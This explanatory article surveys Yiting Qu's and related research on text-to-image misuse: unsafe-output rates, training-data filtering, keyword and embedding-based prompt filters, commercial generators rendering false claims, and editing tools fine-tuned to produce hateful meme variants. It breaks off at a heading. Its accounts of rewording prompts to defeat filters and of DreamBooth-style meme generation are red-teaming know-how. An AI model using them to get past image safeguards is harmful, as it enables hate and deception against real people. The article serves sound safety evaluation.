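# Yiting Qu's recommendations for mitigating misuse of text-to-image generators

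## Yiting Qu's work and the measures it proposes

Yiting Qu is a security researcher at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany. She studies how people misuse text-to-image models, AI systems that produce an image from a written description, and how developers and online platforms can limit the harm. Her papers recommend cleaning the images a model learns from, restricting the descriptions users may type, stopping image-editing tools from learning hateful subjects, and checking finished images.

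Qu writes on her web page that she joined CISPA in November 2021, passed her doctoral defense in May 2025 and has stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Her recommendations appear in four works. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) measures how often four image generators produce unsafe pictures and makes most of the proposals. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which a leading security conference accepted in 2025, tests programs that sort safe images from unsafe ones. *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines AI-made optical illusions that hide a hateful word or symbol inside an innocent scene. Her dissertation, *Mitigating Risks in Real-World and AI-Generated Visual Content* (Qu, 2024), combines the first two studies with work on hateful memes and on fake 3D scans.

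Qu made the recommendations jointly with other researchers. She writes in her dissertation that her supervisor, Yang Zhang, had the idea for the 2023 study, that she ran the experiments, and that she and Xinyue Shen wrote the paper. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of image-generator safety, cites both *Unsafe Diffusion* and *UnsafeBench*.

### From prompt to image, and how to score a filter

Qu's main example is Stable Diffusion, an open model that anyone has been able to download and run since August 2022. The user types a description, or prompt, and the generation procedure itself does not distinguish harmless prompts from harmful ones. A language component turns the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The image component starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the embedding to steer each step toward what the user described. It works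 on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder then expands into visible pixels.

The language component of Stable Diffusion comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. Training pushed the embedding of each image toward the embedding of its caption. As a result, images and texts share one space, where a photograph of a dog lies close to the words "a photo of a dog". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.

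Many safety filters work like the one built into Stable Diffusion, which Qu explained in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, a CISPA interview by Koltermann (2023). The developers define a list of unsafe concepts, such as nudity. The filter calculates the distance between each new image and each concept, and if any distance falls below a threshold, the user sees a black rectangle instead of the picture.

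Precision, recall and the F1 score measure how well such a filter performs. Suppose that 20 of 100 images are unsafe, and that a filter flags 25 images, 15 of which are unsafe. Its precision, the share of flagged images that are unsafe, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of unsafe images that it flags, is 15/20, or 0.75. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here and drops sharply if either one is low. Accuracy, the share of all images labeled correctly, can mislead because a filter that never flagged anything would still be 80% accurate on these images.

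### The 2023 safety assessment

To define unsafe images before counting them, Qu and colleagues derived categories from a model's output. From 13 million posts on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, dated June 2016 to July 2017, they kept 2,470 sentences that had the grammar of a picture caption and that Google's toxicity scorer rated as severely toxic. They added 1,577 prompts from Lexica, a searchable gallery of Stable Diffusion images, by searching for 34 keywords from the content policy of OpenAI's DALL·E image generator.

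Stable Diffusion, with its filter switched off, generated 12,141 images from these prompts. Q16, an existing detector of morally negative pictures, flagged 4,840 of them. A clustering algorithm then sorted the flagged images into 16 groups by how similar their CLIP embeddings were, and two of the researchers described the ten most typical images in each group. Five themes emerged: sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The researchers count an image as unsafe if it fits at least one of them. Five of the 16 groups showed nothing evidently unsafe, and most of the typical images in those groups contained only illegible text, so Q16 had flagged too many images.

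For the main assessment, the team used four sets of prompts. Three were likely to produce unsafe images: 500 of the 4chan sentences, 404 Lexica prompts retrieved with 66 new keywords, and 30 prompts the team wrote by inserting phrases such as "being naked" into a fixed template. The fourth, a baseline, consisted of 500 captions from MS COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects. Four models each generated three images per prompt, 17,208 in all. The researchers could not label that many by hand, so they trained their own classifier. In tests it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.78, so the rates below are estimates.

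| Prompt set | Prompts | Images | Unsafe, all four models | Unsafe, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 500 | 6,000 | 15.83% | 18.13% |
| Lexica | 404 | 4,848 | 27.72% | 39.27% |
| Template | 30 | 360 | 50.56% | 68.89% |
| MS COCO (harmless) | 500 | 6,000 | 0.50% | 0.27% |
| All four sets | 1,434 | 17,208 | 14.56% | 18.92% |
| Three harmful sets only | 934 | 11,208 | about 22% | about 29% |

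The 14.56% in the last row, which press reports repeated, is an average across the other rows, so it depends on the mix of prompts the researchers chose. Harmless captions account for more than a third of the images. Without them, about 2,476 of 11,208 images are unsafe, or 22%. The team deliberately measured the worst case, an adversary who wants unsafe pictures, so neither figure estimates what ordinary users see. The harmless captions come closer to everyday use. About 30 of their images (0.50%) were flagged as unsafe, and the researchers confirmed on inspection that some of them were. One was a sexually explicit picture that Stable Diffusion generated from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's chest.

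Stable Diffusion had the highest overall rate, followed by DALL·E mini (16.64%), Latent Diffusion (15.53%) and a model that the paper's tables label "DALL·E 2" (7.16%). OpenAI had not released DALL·E 2 for others to run, so the team tested an open replica that an independent programmer had built with different training data. The 7.16% is therefore not evidence about OpenAI's product, although Koltermann names "DALL·E 2" among the generators without mentioning the replica. The replica's pictures also matched the harmful prompts least closely, scoring 0.31 against 0.37 to 0.40 for the other models. It may have produced fewer unsafe images partly because it was worse at following prompts in general, and not necessarily because its builder was cautious. All four models date from 2021 or 2022, so the percentages are weak evidence about the far more capable generators of 2026.

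### Measures along the supply chain

Qu and colleagues arrange their main proposals along what they call a text-to-image model's supply chain, which runs from collecting training images, through using the model, to the generated pictures.

Qu and colleagues estimate that 3.46% to 5.80% of the images used to train the four models were unsafe, and they urge developers to filter the data more rigorously before training. This measure has the widest reach because a model that has never learned to draw something can't draw it, at least at first, whether it runs on a company's servers or a private computer. They therefore recommend it for both open models and hosted services.

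The next measure is regulating prompts. A company that runs a generator as an online service sees every request and can refuse those with offensive wording. In a simple test, dropping prompts that contained any of the 66 keywords cut the share of unsafe images from 14.56% to 9.34%. According to the paper, the method does not work for open models such as Stable Diffusion, because no one screens the prompts users enter.

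After an image is generated, a safety classifier checks it. Qu and colleagues do not limit this measure to hosted services, but anyone who runs an open model can remove this safeguard too, as the team did to collect images. For open models, the check therefore works mainly when someone uploads the image to a platform that runs its own classifier. In *On the Generation of Unsafe Images and Hateful Memes From Text-To-Image Models*, a plain-language summary of the study, Qu (2023) asked model developers to train more accurate detectors, particularly for hateful memes. A few months later, she told Koltermann that someone must be able to classify and delete images already circulating online. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues address both developers and platforms, and ask them to train classifiers on AI-generated images as well as photographs.

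This three-part scheme does not cover image-editing tools, which let a user supply a few pictures of a subject and generate new versions of it. In the 2023 experiments, the most effective tool produced usable variants of hateful memes in 24% of attempts. In their closing discussion, Qu and colleagues ask designers of these tools to prevent users from fine-tuning a model on hateful symbols or memes, that is, from training it further on a small set of such images. The paper contains no working example. They also argue that a shared definition of unsafe content would make thorough audits of text-to-image models possible, but they do not propose audits of editing tools. Finally, they call for tools that can tell AI-generated images from human-made ones, which would help moderators spot organized hate campaigns.

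The dissertation proposes nothing further on editing. Its chapter on text-to-image models repeats the request almost word for word and omits the paragraph on definitions and audits. Qu does add a judgment of the measures she had discussed for these models: "none of them are effective enough" to reduce the generation of unsafe images. She plans to develop a fast safety checker built into the model, which might close the gap that open models leave, provided that users cannot remove it.

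Qu told Koltermann that "there needs to be a trade-off between freedom and security of content." She took a firm position only on circulation, saying "I think strict regulation makes sense" to keep such images from spreading widely on mainstream platforms. She did not say who should regulate, or by what rules. The technology site TNW carried both remarks four days later in *‘Unsafe’ AI images proliferate online* (2023). The remarks suggest that she would restrict distribution most heavily and allow more freedom in what people generate privately, though she did not say so explicitly.

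### The dispute over what counts as unsafe

Every proposed measure depends on being able to tell which images are unsafe. Qu and colleagues concede that their field has no accurate and comprehensive definition of unsafe images, and they urge researchers to develop one with the companies and engineers who build the models. They expect a definition to lead to fuller audits, better detection tools and safer models. They also admit that their own list of unsafe categories has gaps, including the omission of self-harm.

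The political category is the hardest to defend. Its definition covers images "associated with political ideas, politicians, and movements," with ballot boxes and protests among the examples. By this definition, a picture of a peaceful march is unsafe in the same sense as a picture of a mutilated body. One sample prompt from the supposedly harmful Lexica set asks for a smiling Donald Trump with an armful of green "chaos emeralds", which are treasures from a video game. OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E also covered political content, and a realistic fake of a politician can mislead voters, but that harm comes from deception, which the policy lists separately. The choice of source probably also contributed to the category, since a political message board in the year of a US presidential election was bound to yield political pictures.

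Counting political images as unsafe also raises the reported rates. They were the largest unsafe category for Stable Diffusion, at 5.83% of all the images it generated. Based on the published figures, excluding the category would lower Stable Diffusion's overall unsafe rate from 18.92% to between 13% and 15%, depending on how many political images also carry another unsafe label. The estimate for training data would fall far more, because most of the images the classifier flagged there were political.

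In *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of safety are subjective and vary with cultural background. For a single standard, they adopted all 11 categories of OpenAI's policy: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. These categories fill the gap on self-harm and keep political content. Using them also ties a research standard to one company's terms of use. OpenAI rewrote those terms in January 2024, although Qu and colleagues note that the main categories remained. They leave open whether unsafe content is still unsafe in a painting or drawing, but in their own work they judge content and intention regardless of style.

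Even people who share a definition apply it differently. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When members of Qu's team labeled images as safe or unsafe, their kappa was 0.49 in the 2023 study and 0.47 in *UnsafeBench*. They agreed much more on concrete questions, with 0.85 on whether a generated meme showed both the original figure and its new target, and 0.78 on whether a hidden message was visible in an optical illusion. The annotators were colleagues on the same project, so a wider public would be unlikely to agree more.

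PerspectiveVision, the classifier that came out of *UnsafeBench*, lets users select which categories count as unsafe, so a platform that regards political pictures as legitimate can leave them out. This makes results harder to compare, since two platforms with different settings could run the tool on the same images and report quite different rates of unsafe images.

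## Removing unsafe images from training data

Developers who want to clean a training set have to judge hundreds of millions of images, so they leave most of the work to a program that scores each image by how likely it is to be unsafe. They choose a threshold, drop every image that scores above it, and train the model on the rest. A stricter threshold removes more unsafe images, but also more harmless ones.

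Qu and colleagues recommend curating training data because they regard unsafe images in it as the root cause of unsafe output, since a model learns to draw what its training images show. Qu told Koltermann in 2023 that such images are the main reason a model poses risks later on. The evidence in the 2023 paper is thin, consisting of an estimate of how many training images are unsafe and a comparison of four models whose results go slightly against the claim. A much better test came in 2026.

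### How many training images are unsafe

Qu and colleagues ran their own classifier on random samples of 700,000 training images per model and estimated that 3.46% to 5.80% of the images were unsafe.

| Model | Any category | Political | Disturbing | Sexually explicit | Violent | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5.29% | 3.99% | 0.45% | 0.48% | 0.33% | 0.09% |
| Latent Diffusion | 5.80% | 3.65% | 1.22% | 0.59% | 0.32% | 0.13% |
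| DALL·E 2 replica | 5.66% | 3.58% | 1.01% | 0.67% | 0.38% | 0.15% |
| DALL·E mini | 3.46% | 2.07% | 1.01% | 0.10% | 0.27% | 0.06% |

Political images make up 60% to 75% of the flagged total. Without them, the estimate falls to between 1.3% and 2.3%.

The classifier also makes mistakes, and its published scores give a rough idea of how many. The team labeled 800 generated images, found 580 of them safe, and kept 40% of the set for testing. If the test set had the same mix, it held about 232 safe and 88 unsafe images. With a recall of 0.78, the classifier caught about 69 of the unsafe images. Its precision of 0.87 implies that it flagged about 79 images in total, about 10 of them safe. Ten out of 232 is a false-positive rate of roughly 4%. At that rate, a training set with no unsafe images would appear to be about 4% unsafe, which is close to the estimate itself.

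The true error rate on training images is probably lower. The figure for DALL·E mini is already below 4%. Of the images the four models generated from harmless captions, the classifier flagged only 0.50%, some of them correctly. The test images were harder to classify, since three-quarters came from prompts meant to produce unsafe images and many of the safe ones must have been close to unsafe. Web images are probably easier than the test images but harder than those generated from harmless captions. They include news photographs and campaign posters, which captions about everyday objects rarely produce, and the classifier was trained only on AI-generated images. Checking a few hundred of the flagged training images by hand would narrow the range considerably.

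*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check on the 2023 estimate. It ran four other classifiers on 1.5 million photographs from the web, about a fifth of them from the LAION collections that also supplied training data for three of the four 2023 models. The classifiers flagged between 0.94% and 3.38% of the photographs as unsafe. The non-political part of the 2023 estimate falls within that range, so one or two unsafe images per hundred is believable. The political part depends mostly on whether one accepts political images as a category of unsafe content.

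### Why four models cannot settle the question

If unsafe training images drive unsafe output, models trained on more unsafe images should generate more of them. Qu and colleagues checked this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. A pair of models is concordant if the one with the higher share of unsafe training images also has the higher share of unsafe output, and discordant if it has the lower share. Tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

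Ranked from most to least unsafe by training data, the models are Latent Diffusion, the DALL·E 2 replica, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E mini. Ranked by output, they are Stable Diffusion, DALL·E mini, Latent Diffusion and the replica. Only two of the six possible pairs, Stable Diffusion with DALL·E mini and Latent Diffusion with the replica, are in the same order in both rankings. Kendall's tau is therefore (2 − 4) ÷ 6, or −0.33. The mismatch is greatest for hateful images, where DALL·E mini had the smallest share in its training data and the largest in its output.

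This result does not refute the causal claim. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and 9 of those rankings give a tau of −0.33 or lower, so a result at least this negative would occur by chance 9 times in 24. Even perfect agreement would occur by chance once in 24 times, so no result from four models could have been convincing in either direction. Three of the four training shares also lie within about half a percentage point of each other, a small gap given the classifier's error rate. The models also differ in design, text encoders (the language components that read the prompt) and many other ways that could affect the output. The researchers conclude that unsafe training images explain why models can generate unsafe pictures at all, but not why some do so more often than others.

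They propose a second explanation for that difference, which is that a model that interprets harmful prompts better will produce more of the content those prompts describe. The clearest case is the replica, which was both the worst at following harmful prompts and the least unsafe. This explanation fits the four models better than the training-data ranking does, although the two measurements overlap, because a picture that faithfully shows a harmful scene will score both as a good match and as unsafe.

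A study of newer generators gives the idea more support. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2023 paper, compared two Stable Diffusion 3.5 models with five multimodal language models, which handle text and generate images in a single system. Most of the 1,184 prompts came from the 2023 paper's three sets of harmful prompts. On a set of longer, more detailed prompts, the Stable Diffusion models averaged 28% and 20% unsafe images, while the multimodal models averaged between 30% and 61%.

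Leng and colleagues then examined 50 slang-heavy 4chan prompts. The two Stable Diffusion models produced damaged images, such as garbled lettering or meaningless pixels, in 80% and 66% of attempts, and the safety classifier nearly always labeled these images safe. No multimodal model produced damaged images in more than 4.5% of attempts. Replacing the offensive words with harmless ones left the damage about as common, so it came from the older design's failure to parse the sentences, not from a refusal to draw them. The team also tested a rival explanation, that multimodal models rewrite prompts to be nastier, and found that the rewrites were milder than the originals.

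Their study does not hold training data constant, so differences in that data may explain part of the gap. The gap also depends on which classifier is used. The team's preferred tool agreed with human labels on 89.2% of a sample, compared with 73.5% for the 2023 classifier. When the team rescored the images with the 2023 classifier, one multimodal model (Janus) was rated safer than both Stable Diffusion models on the longer prompts. Still, Friedrich and colleagues found a similar pattern over time. Across 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the unsafe share rose by about 6 percentage points a year. They name growing capability as one plausible reason.

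### A controlled test

To isolate the effect of training data, Friedrich and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model repeatedly, changing only the images. They started with 7.94 million AI-generated images with captions. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that sorts unsafe images into nine categories, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The team removed the flagged images from one version of the dataset and added duplicates of them to two others. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 from prompts designed to elicit unsafe content and 1,000 from harmless prompts.

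| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

The first four rows provide causal evidence that more unsafe training images lead to more unsafe output, which the 2023 comparison could not provide. Three other classifiers gave different absolute rates from LlavaGuard but showed the same pattern. The output rate changes fastest when the unsafe share of the training data is near zero. Cutting that share from 5% to 1.2% lowered the output rate by 4.9 points, and removing the last 1.2% lowered it by another 4. A good part of the benefit is therefore lost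 if a filter leaves one unsafe image in a hundred.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 26.2% unsafe output in a dataset of 1 million, but 20.6% in one of nearly 8 million. When the share stayed at 1.2%, a dataset with an eighth as many unsafe images gave almost the same result as the full one. The smallest dataset did worse, possibly because it offered too little variety. These results support Qu's advice to developers, in a 2023 summary, to minimize the "proportion of unsafe images". However, in training runs of equal length, a higher share also means that the model sees each unsafe image more often. To check whether this repetition mattered, the team trained one model with a 0.6% share for twice as long, and its rate of unsafe output rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

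Removing unsafe images from the original dataset lowered the share of unsafe output on harmful prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about a fifth. On harmless prompts, filtering made no measurable difference, and about 1% of the output was unsafe whatever the training data. The paper's larger figure, a drop of roughly 10 points, is measured from the dataset with 5% unsafe images.

The 16.6% rate that remained after complete filtering is the hardest result to reconcile with the root-cause claim. To test whether LlavaGuard had missed many unsafe images, the researchers rebuilt the dataset from images that all four classifiers labeled safe. This discarded another 14.7%, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. AI-generated training pictures seem an unlikely explanation, because filtered photographs from the web gave a higher rate, 23.1%. The researchers think the model assembles unsafe scenes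 from parts it learned in harmless pictures. The exact remaining rate is uncertain, since the four classifiers' estimates for the same model range from 9.2% to 19.3%.

The text encoder accounts for some of the unsafe images that remain after filtering. With SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe concepts, the fully filtered model produced 9.6% unsafe images instead of 16.6%. SafeCLIP with unfiltered data produced 13.0%, so in this experiment changing the encoder helped more than filtering the data, and doing both worked best. However, developers have to choose an encoder before training because they cannot easily swap it later.

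Filtering also worked unevenly across categories. Nudity and sexual content in the generated images closely tracked the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no significant relationship to it. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like, but an image is often hateful because of how it combines ordinary elements. This makes filtering less promising against the hateful memes that concerned the 2023 study. LlavaGuard has no political category, so the experiment could not test whether removing political images, the largest group in the 2023 estimate, would have any effect.

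Further training can also reduce the benefit. Training the cleanest model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers rated safe, raised its unsafe rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The experiment covers only one model design and datasets of at most 9 million images. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which develops image generators and supplied computing power, but the team has released its models and labels to researchers.

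### Removing a whole subject

Child-safety organizations, including Thorn, recommend broader filtering that keeps all pictures of children out of datasets containing adult sexual content. Removing only illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection such filtering provides in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. For legal and ethical reasons, they measured a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses.

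The researchers compared more than 20 automatic methods for detecting children in captioned images. The best found 93.9% of them, but it also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. On a collection of 2.3 million images, it discarded 27% of the data and still left an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. Millions of such pictures would remain in a collection of billions. Models trained on the filtered data produced the test images less readily, but the added difficulty was too small to stop a determined offender. They conclude that filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it publishes the model, since users can then train it further.

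Perfect removal would do better against ordinary prompts. The team could not get Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model's training. But a cartoon character has a single design, and a model trained without images of it has little to build it from. Violence can look many different ways, which may be why Friedrich and colleagues still found some unsafe output when 0% of the training images were unsafe.

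The two studies differ on how dataset size affects filtering. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to protect less in larger datasets, because more unsafe images get past the filter and the models generalize better. *No Safe Dose* found that the share of unsafe images matters, not their number, which suggests that size alone should do less harm. Neither team trained a model on billions of images.

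The two studies' findings on side effects also seem to differ. Friedrich and colleagues measured no loss of image quality, while Creţu and colleagues found that filtered models drew noticeably older women for the prompt "mother" and, on one dataset, had more trouble drawing playgrounds. A detector with fewer false alarms removed some of these distortions but introduced others. One obvious reason is that removing 1.2% of a dataset does less damage than removing 27%. Another is how the effects were measured. Overall quality scores hardly changed in the child-filtering study either, and the distortions appeared only when the team examined individual subjects. Nobody has yet examined a general safety filter's effects on individual subjects that closely.

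### What developers filter

Some filtering was already standard before the 2023 paper appeared. Qu and colleagues note that the makers of LAION-400M, Latent Diffusion's training set, had removed sexual and other "not safe for work" images. LAION-400M still had the highest estimated unsafe share of the four. According to Creţu and colleagues, the makers of the larger LAION-5B removed illegal material, using keyword searches and fingerprints of known abuse images, and gave the remaining images a "not safe for work" score. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 used that score to leave out the most explicit pictures, but later studies found that the model could still generate sexual content. The screening also missed some illegal images. According to *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that a dataset used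 to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 contained more than 1,000 verified abuse images.

Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have since pledged to follow the child-safety recommendations. Creţu complained to Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that many companies endorse such measures without disclosing which ones they use or how well those work.

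None of this counts as adopting Qu's advice. The LAION filters and Stable Diffusion 2 predate it, and the pledges refer to recommendations from Thorn and its partners. *No Safe Dose*, which has an author at an image-generator company, cites *Unsafe Diffusion*, but as an example of testing models for failures, not as a reason to clean their training data.

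## Filtering prompts and restricting image-editing tools

After building a model, developers can still control the prompts users write and the pictures they give to editing tools. Qu and colleagues recommend screening prompts in online services and preventing editing tools from learning hateful subjects. Both measures are easiest to enforce when a company runs the model on its own servers.

### Keyword lists

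A keyword filter refuses any prompt that contains a word on its list. It takes almost no compute, and the operator can always see why it blocked something. But it ignores meaning, so it will refuse a request for bridesmaid dresses in nude tones if "nude" is on the list, and allow a violent scene described in everyday words.

Qu and colleagues tested a list of 66 keywords: 17 sexual, 14 violent, 13 disturbing, 11 hateful and 11 political. They removed every prompt that contained any of these keywords and checked the images from the remaining prompts. The share of unsafe images fell from 14.56% to 9.34%, a relative reduction of about 36%.

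This result probably overstates the method's effectiveness, because the team had used the same 66 keywords to collect the Lexica prompts. The filter would naturally catch many of them. Based on the published rates, deleting only the 404 Lexica prompts would leave 12,360 images, about 1,162 of them unsafe. That is 9.40%, almost the reported figure. The filter may not have removed exactly those prompts, since Lexica's search returns similar images as well as exact matches, and some of the 4chan sentences presumably contained keywords too. Still, the test provides little evidence of how the filter would perform on prompts from other sources.

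The 36% also isn't the share of unsafe images that the filter blocked, because the second rate leaves out the blocked requests. If the filter had removed exactly the Lexica set, it would have blocked about 1,344 of 2,506 unsafe images, or 54%, along with some 3,500 safe ones. Qu and colleagues do not report how many harmless requests their list blocks, which any service would want to know before adopting it. A word list also can't stop unsafe images that come from innocent wording, such as the teddy bear caption in the 2023 assessment. For open models, where nobody screens the prompts, the researchers call for more sophisticated techniques.

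A larger test has a similar flaw. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 prompts in 14 risk categories based on the usage policies of seven companies and platforms. They generated two images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted a prompt as successful if at least one image showed the intended risky content. The table gives the share of successful prompts.

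| Filter | All categories | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Political figures | Logos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | 97.6% | 85.2% | 91.4% | 73.7% |
| Keyword list | 11.9% | 2.1% | 22.1% | 17.8% | 2.3% |
| Text classifier | 17.0% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 30.7% | 62.7% |
| Both, plus two image filters | 8.9% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 17.7% | 2.3% |

The keyword list's excellent-looking 11.9% comes from testing it on the same benchmark prompts the team used to build it. A language model extracted keywords from each prompt, and the researchers kept the 20 most frequent in most categories. For politicians, logos and cartoon characters, they listed every name that appeared. They built their own list because existing ones missed too many of the risks, which suggests that an ordinary list would do worse.

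The text classifier had no such advantage, so its 17.0% is more informative. It judges a prompt by its encoded meaning instead of looking up words, and it did badly on logos, probably because its makers designed it to find sexual and offensive text. Zhang and colleagues also found that rewording can defeat each type of filter, and some reworded requests succeeded against all the filters combined.

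### Reading the encoded prompt

Newer defenses examine the representation of the prompt that the image generator works from. In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which splits a prompt into words and word fragments, adds a marker at the end, and converts each item into a list of 768 numbers. They found that the end marker's list gathers information from the whole prompt. When they plotted the end markers' lists for different prompts, harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, even when the harmful ones contained no explicit words.

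SafeGuider uses this pattern in two steps. A small neural network takes the end marker's 768 numbers and gives the prompt a safety score between 0 and 1. Prompts that score above 0.5 go straight to the image generator. For the rest, the system searches for words to remove so that the score becomes high enough while the text stays close to its original meaning. The user then gets a picture of the harmless part of the request instead of a refusal.

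The researchers trained the network on about 80% of a collection of 9,275 harmless captions and 10,585 harmful prompts. They tested it on the rest and on four sets of harmful prompts from other sources. SafeGuider missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of the harmful prompts, depending on the set. OpenAI's text moderation service missed between 26% and 99%, and Microsoft's between 2% and 85%, although both companies built these services to moderate text in general, not image requests.

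SafeGuider rarely flagged harmless requests. It wrongly flagged 0.70% of the held-out captions and 0.15% of captions from MS COCO. An open text classifier with the same name as the one Zhang and colleagues used refused 29% and 35% of these two sets, which would make it unusable in most products. SafeGuider's false alarms also do less harm than a refusal, because the user still receives a picture. On average, the full system added about 12 seconds to an image that took 65 seconds to generate, mostly for the rewriting step. However, rewriting is less thorough than refusal, as it removed only 82% to 93% of the nudity, depending on the test set.

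These results are much stronger than those of the keyword test, but there is reason to expect weaker performance in practice. Both sets of harmless prompts consist of image captions, whereas many of the harmful prompts came from people writing for image generators, who often add instructions about style and lighting, so the network may have learned partly to tell captions from generator prompts. Testing it on harmless prompts from a gallery such as Lexica would show whether it wrongly flags ordinary users' artistic requests.

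The labels are also a problem, because Qi and colleagues treated every prompt in their harmful sets as unsafe, including those from I2P, a collection of real users' prompts. When Zhang and colleagues ran I2P prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, detectors flagged only 34% of the images. So some of the prompts that the commercial services appeared to miss often produce harmless pictures, and SafeGuider's low miss rate partly reflects its strictness.

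SafeGuider also works with newer models. On Flux, an open generator, it cut the success rate of I2P's sexual prompts from 64.6% to 6.4%. But anyone who downloads Flux can run it without SafeGuider, so SafeGuider improves on keyword lists only for hosted services.

### Commercial generators in 2026

Companies that run their own generators can apply any of these checks. A benchmark from October 2026 shows one large gap in their safeguards. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 false claims and requested images of each claim in ten formats, such as a newspaper page, an official document or a phone alert. They sent these undisguised requests to four commercial generators. They counted an attempt as successful only if an AI judge gave the image the top score for presenting the claim as true.

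By this standard, Google's Nano Banana 2 fully rendered 55.8% of the false claims, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Flash 73.2%, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 77.0% and xAI's Grok Imagen 2.0 89.4%. A keyword filter stopped only 8.8% to 21.3% of attempts, which is unsurprising since a false report about an election or a vaccine needs no offensive words.

GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 identified every claim as false when asked to check it, but still drew most of them. Adding an instruction to verify the claim before drawing stopped 76.2% of attempts with GPT-Image-2 and 93.0% with Nano Banana 2. It stopped only 35.7% with Grok Imagen 2.0, which had identified only 58% of the claims as false. Checking a request's claims can therefore stop misuse that word lists miss, provided that the model can identify the claims as false.

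The benchmark covers deception, one of the 11 categories in *UnsafeBench*, but not the sexual, violent or hateful images at the center of the 2023 study. Companies may guard against those much more carefully. Some of the failed attempts are also weak evidence that safeguards worked. All four generators did worst with documentary photographs, which have less room to spell out a claim than a newspaper page. GPT-Image-2 succeeded with only 23.9% of these photographs, but their average score was still 3.99 out of 5, so the generator often drew the claim incompletely rather than refusing.

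### How editing tools produce hateful memes

Prompt filters are even less useful when the harmful element is in a picture that the user supplies. Qu and colleagues tested this with hateful memes, which spread partly because people keep adapting them to new targets. They first typed the names of 20 popular memes into the four generators. DALL·E mini drew four of them recognizably, and the other three generators, including Stable Diffusion, drew none. The researchers then gave Stable Diffusion example pictures through three editing methods.

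DreamBooth retrains the whole model on a few pictures of a subject and ties that subject to a new placeholder word. Textual Inversion leaves the model unchanged and learns only the embedding of one new word. SDEdit involves no training and starts generation from a noisy version of the supplied picture instead of pure random noise, so the result keeps much of the original's composition.

The experiment used two memes: Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, and Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that hate groups have adopted. The team based its requests on 150 real variants, each aimed at a known person, group, country or organization. Each method produced 2,400 images. Two of the researchers judged 50 randomly chosen images for each combination of meme and method, 300 in total. They counted an image as successful if it kept the meme's features and clearly showed the new target.

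| Method | What it changes | Happy Merchant | Pepe the Frog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | The whole model | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| Textual Inversion | One new word | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| SDEdit | The starting point | 14% | 6% | 10% |

Each average is based on 100 images, so the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval for DreamBooth is about 17% to 33%. Its lead over the other two methods is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 9% and 10% is not meaningful.

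The team's two automatic scores, both based on CLIP similarity, ranked different methods first. SDEdit's images were nearly as close to the original memes as the real variants were (0.78 against 0.79), while DreamBooth's were less close (0.73). DreamBooth's images matched the written descriptions of the target best, but only narrowly (0.18, against 0.17 for SDEdit and 0.16 for Textual Inversion). A successful variant needs to combine the original meme with the new target, and an image that stays very close to the original has little room for the target.

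A success rate of 24% is also more worrying than it sounds, because a person who wants to spread hate can discard the failures. Retraining took about 15 minutes on a powerful server, after which the model could produce any number of images. Qu and colleagues argue that generators are faster and require less skill than Photoshop, which is plausible, but they did not time people making the same memes.

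### Refusing to learn hateful subjects

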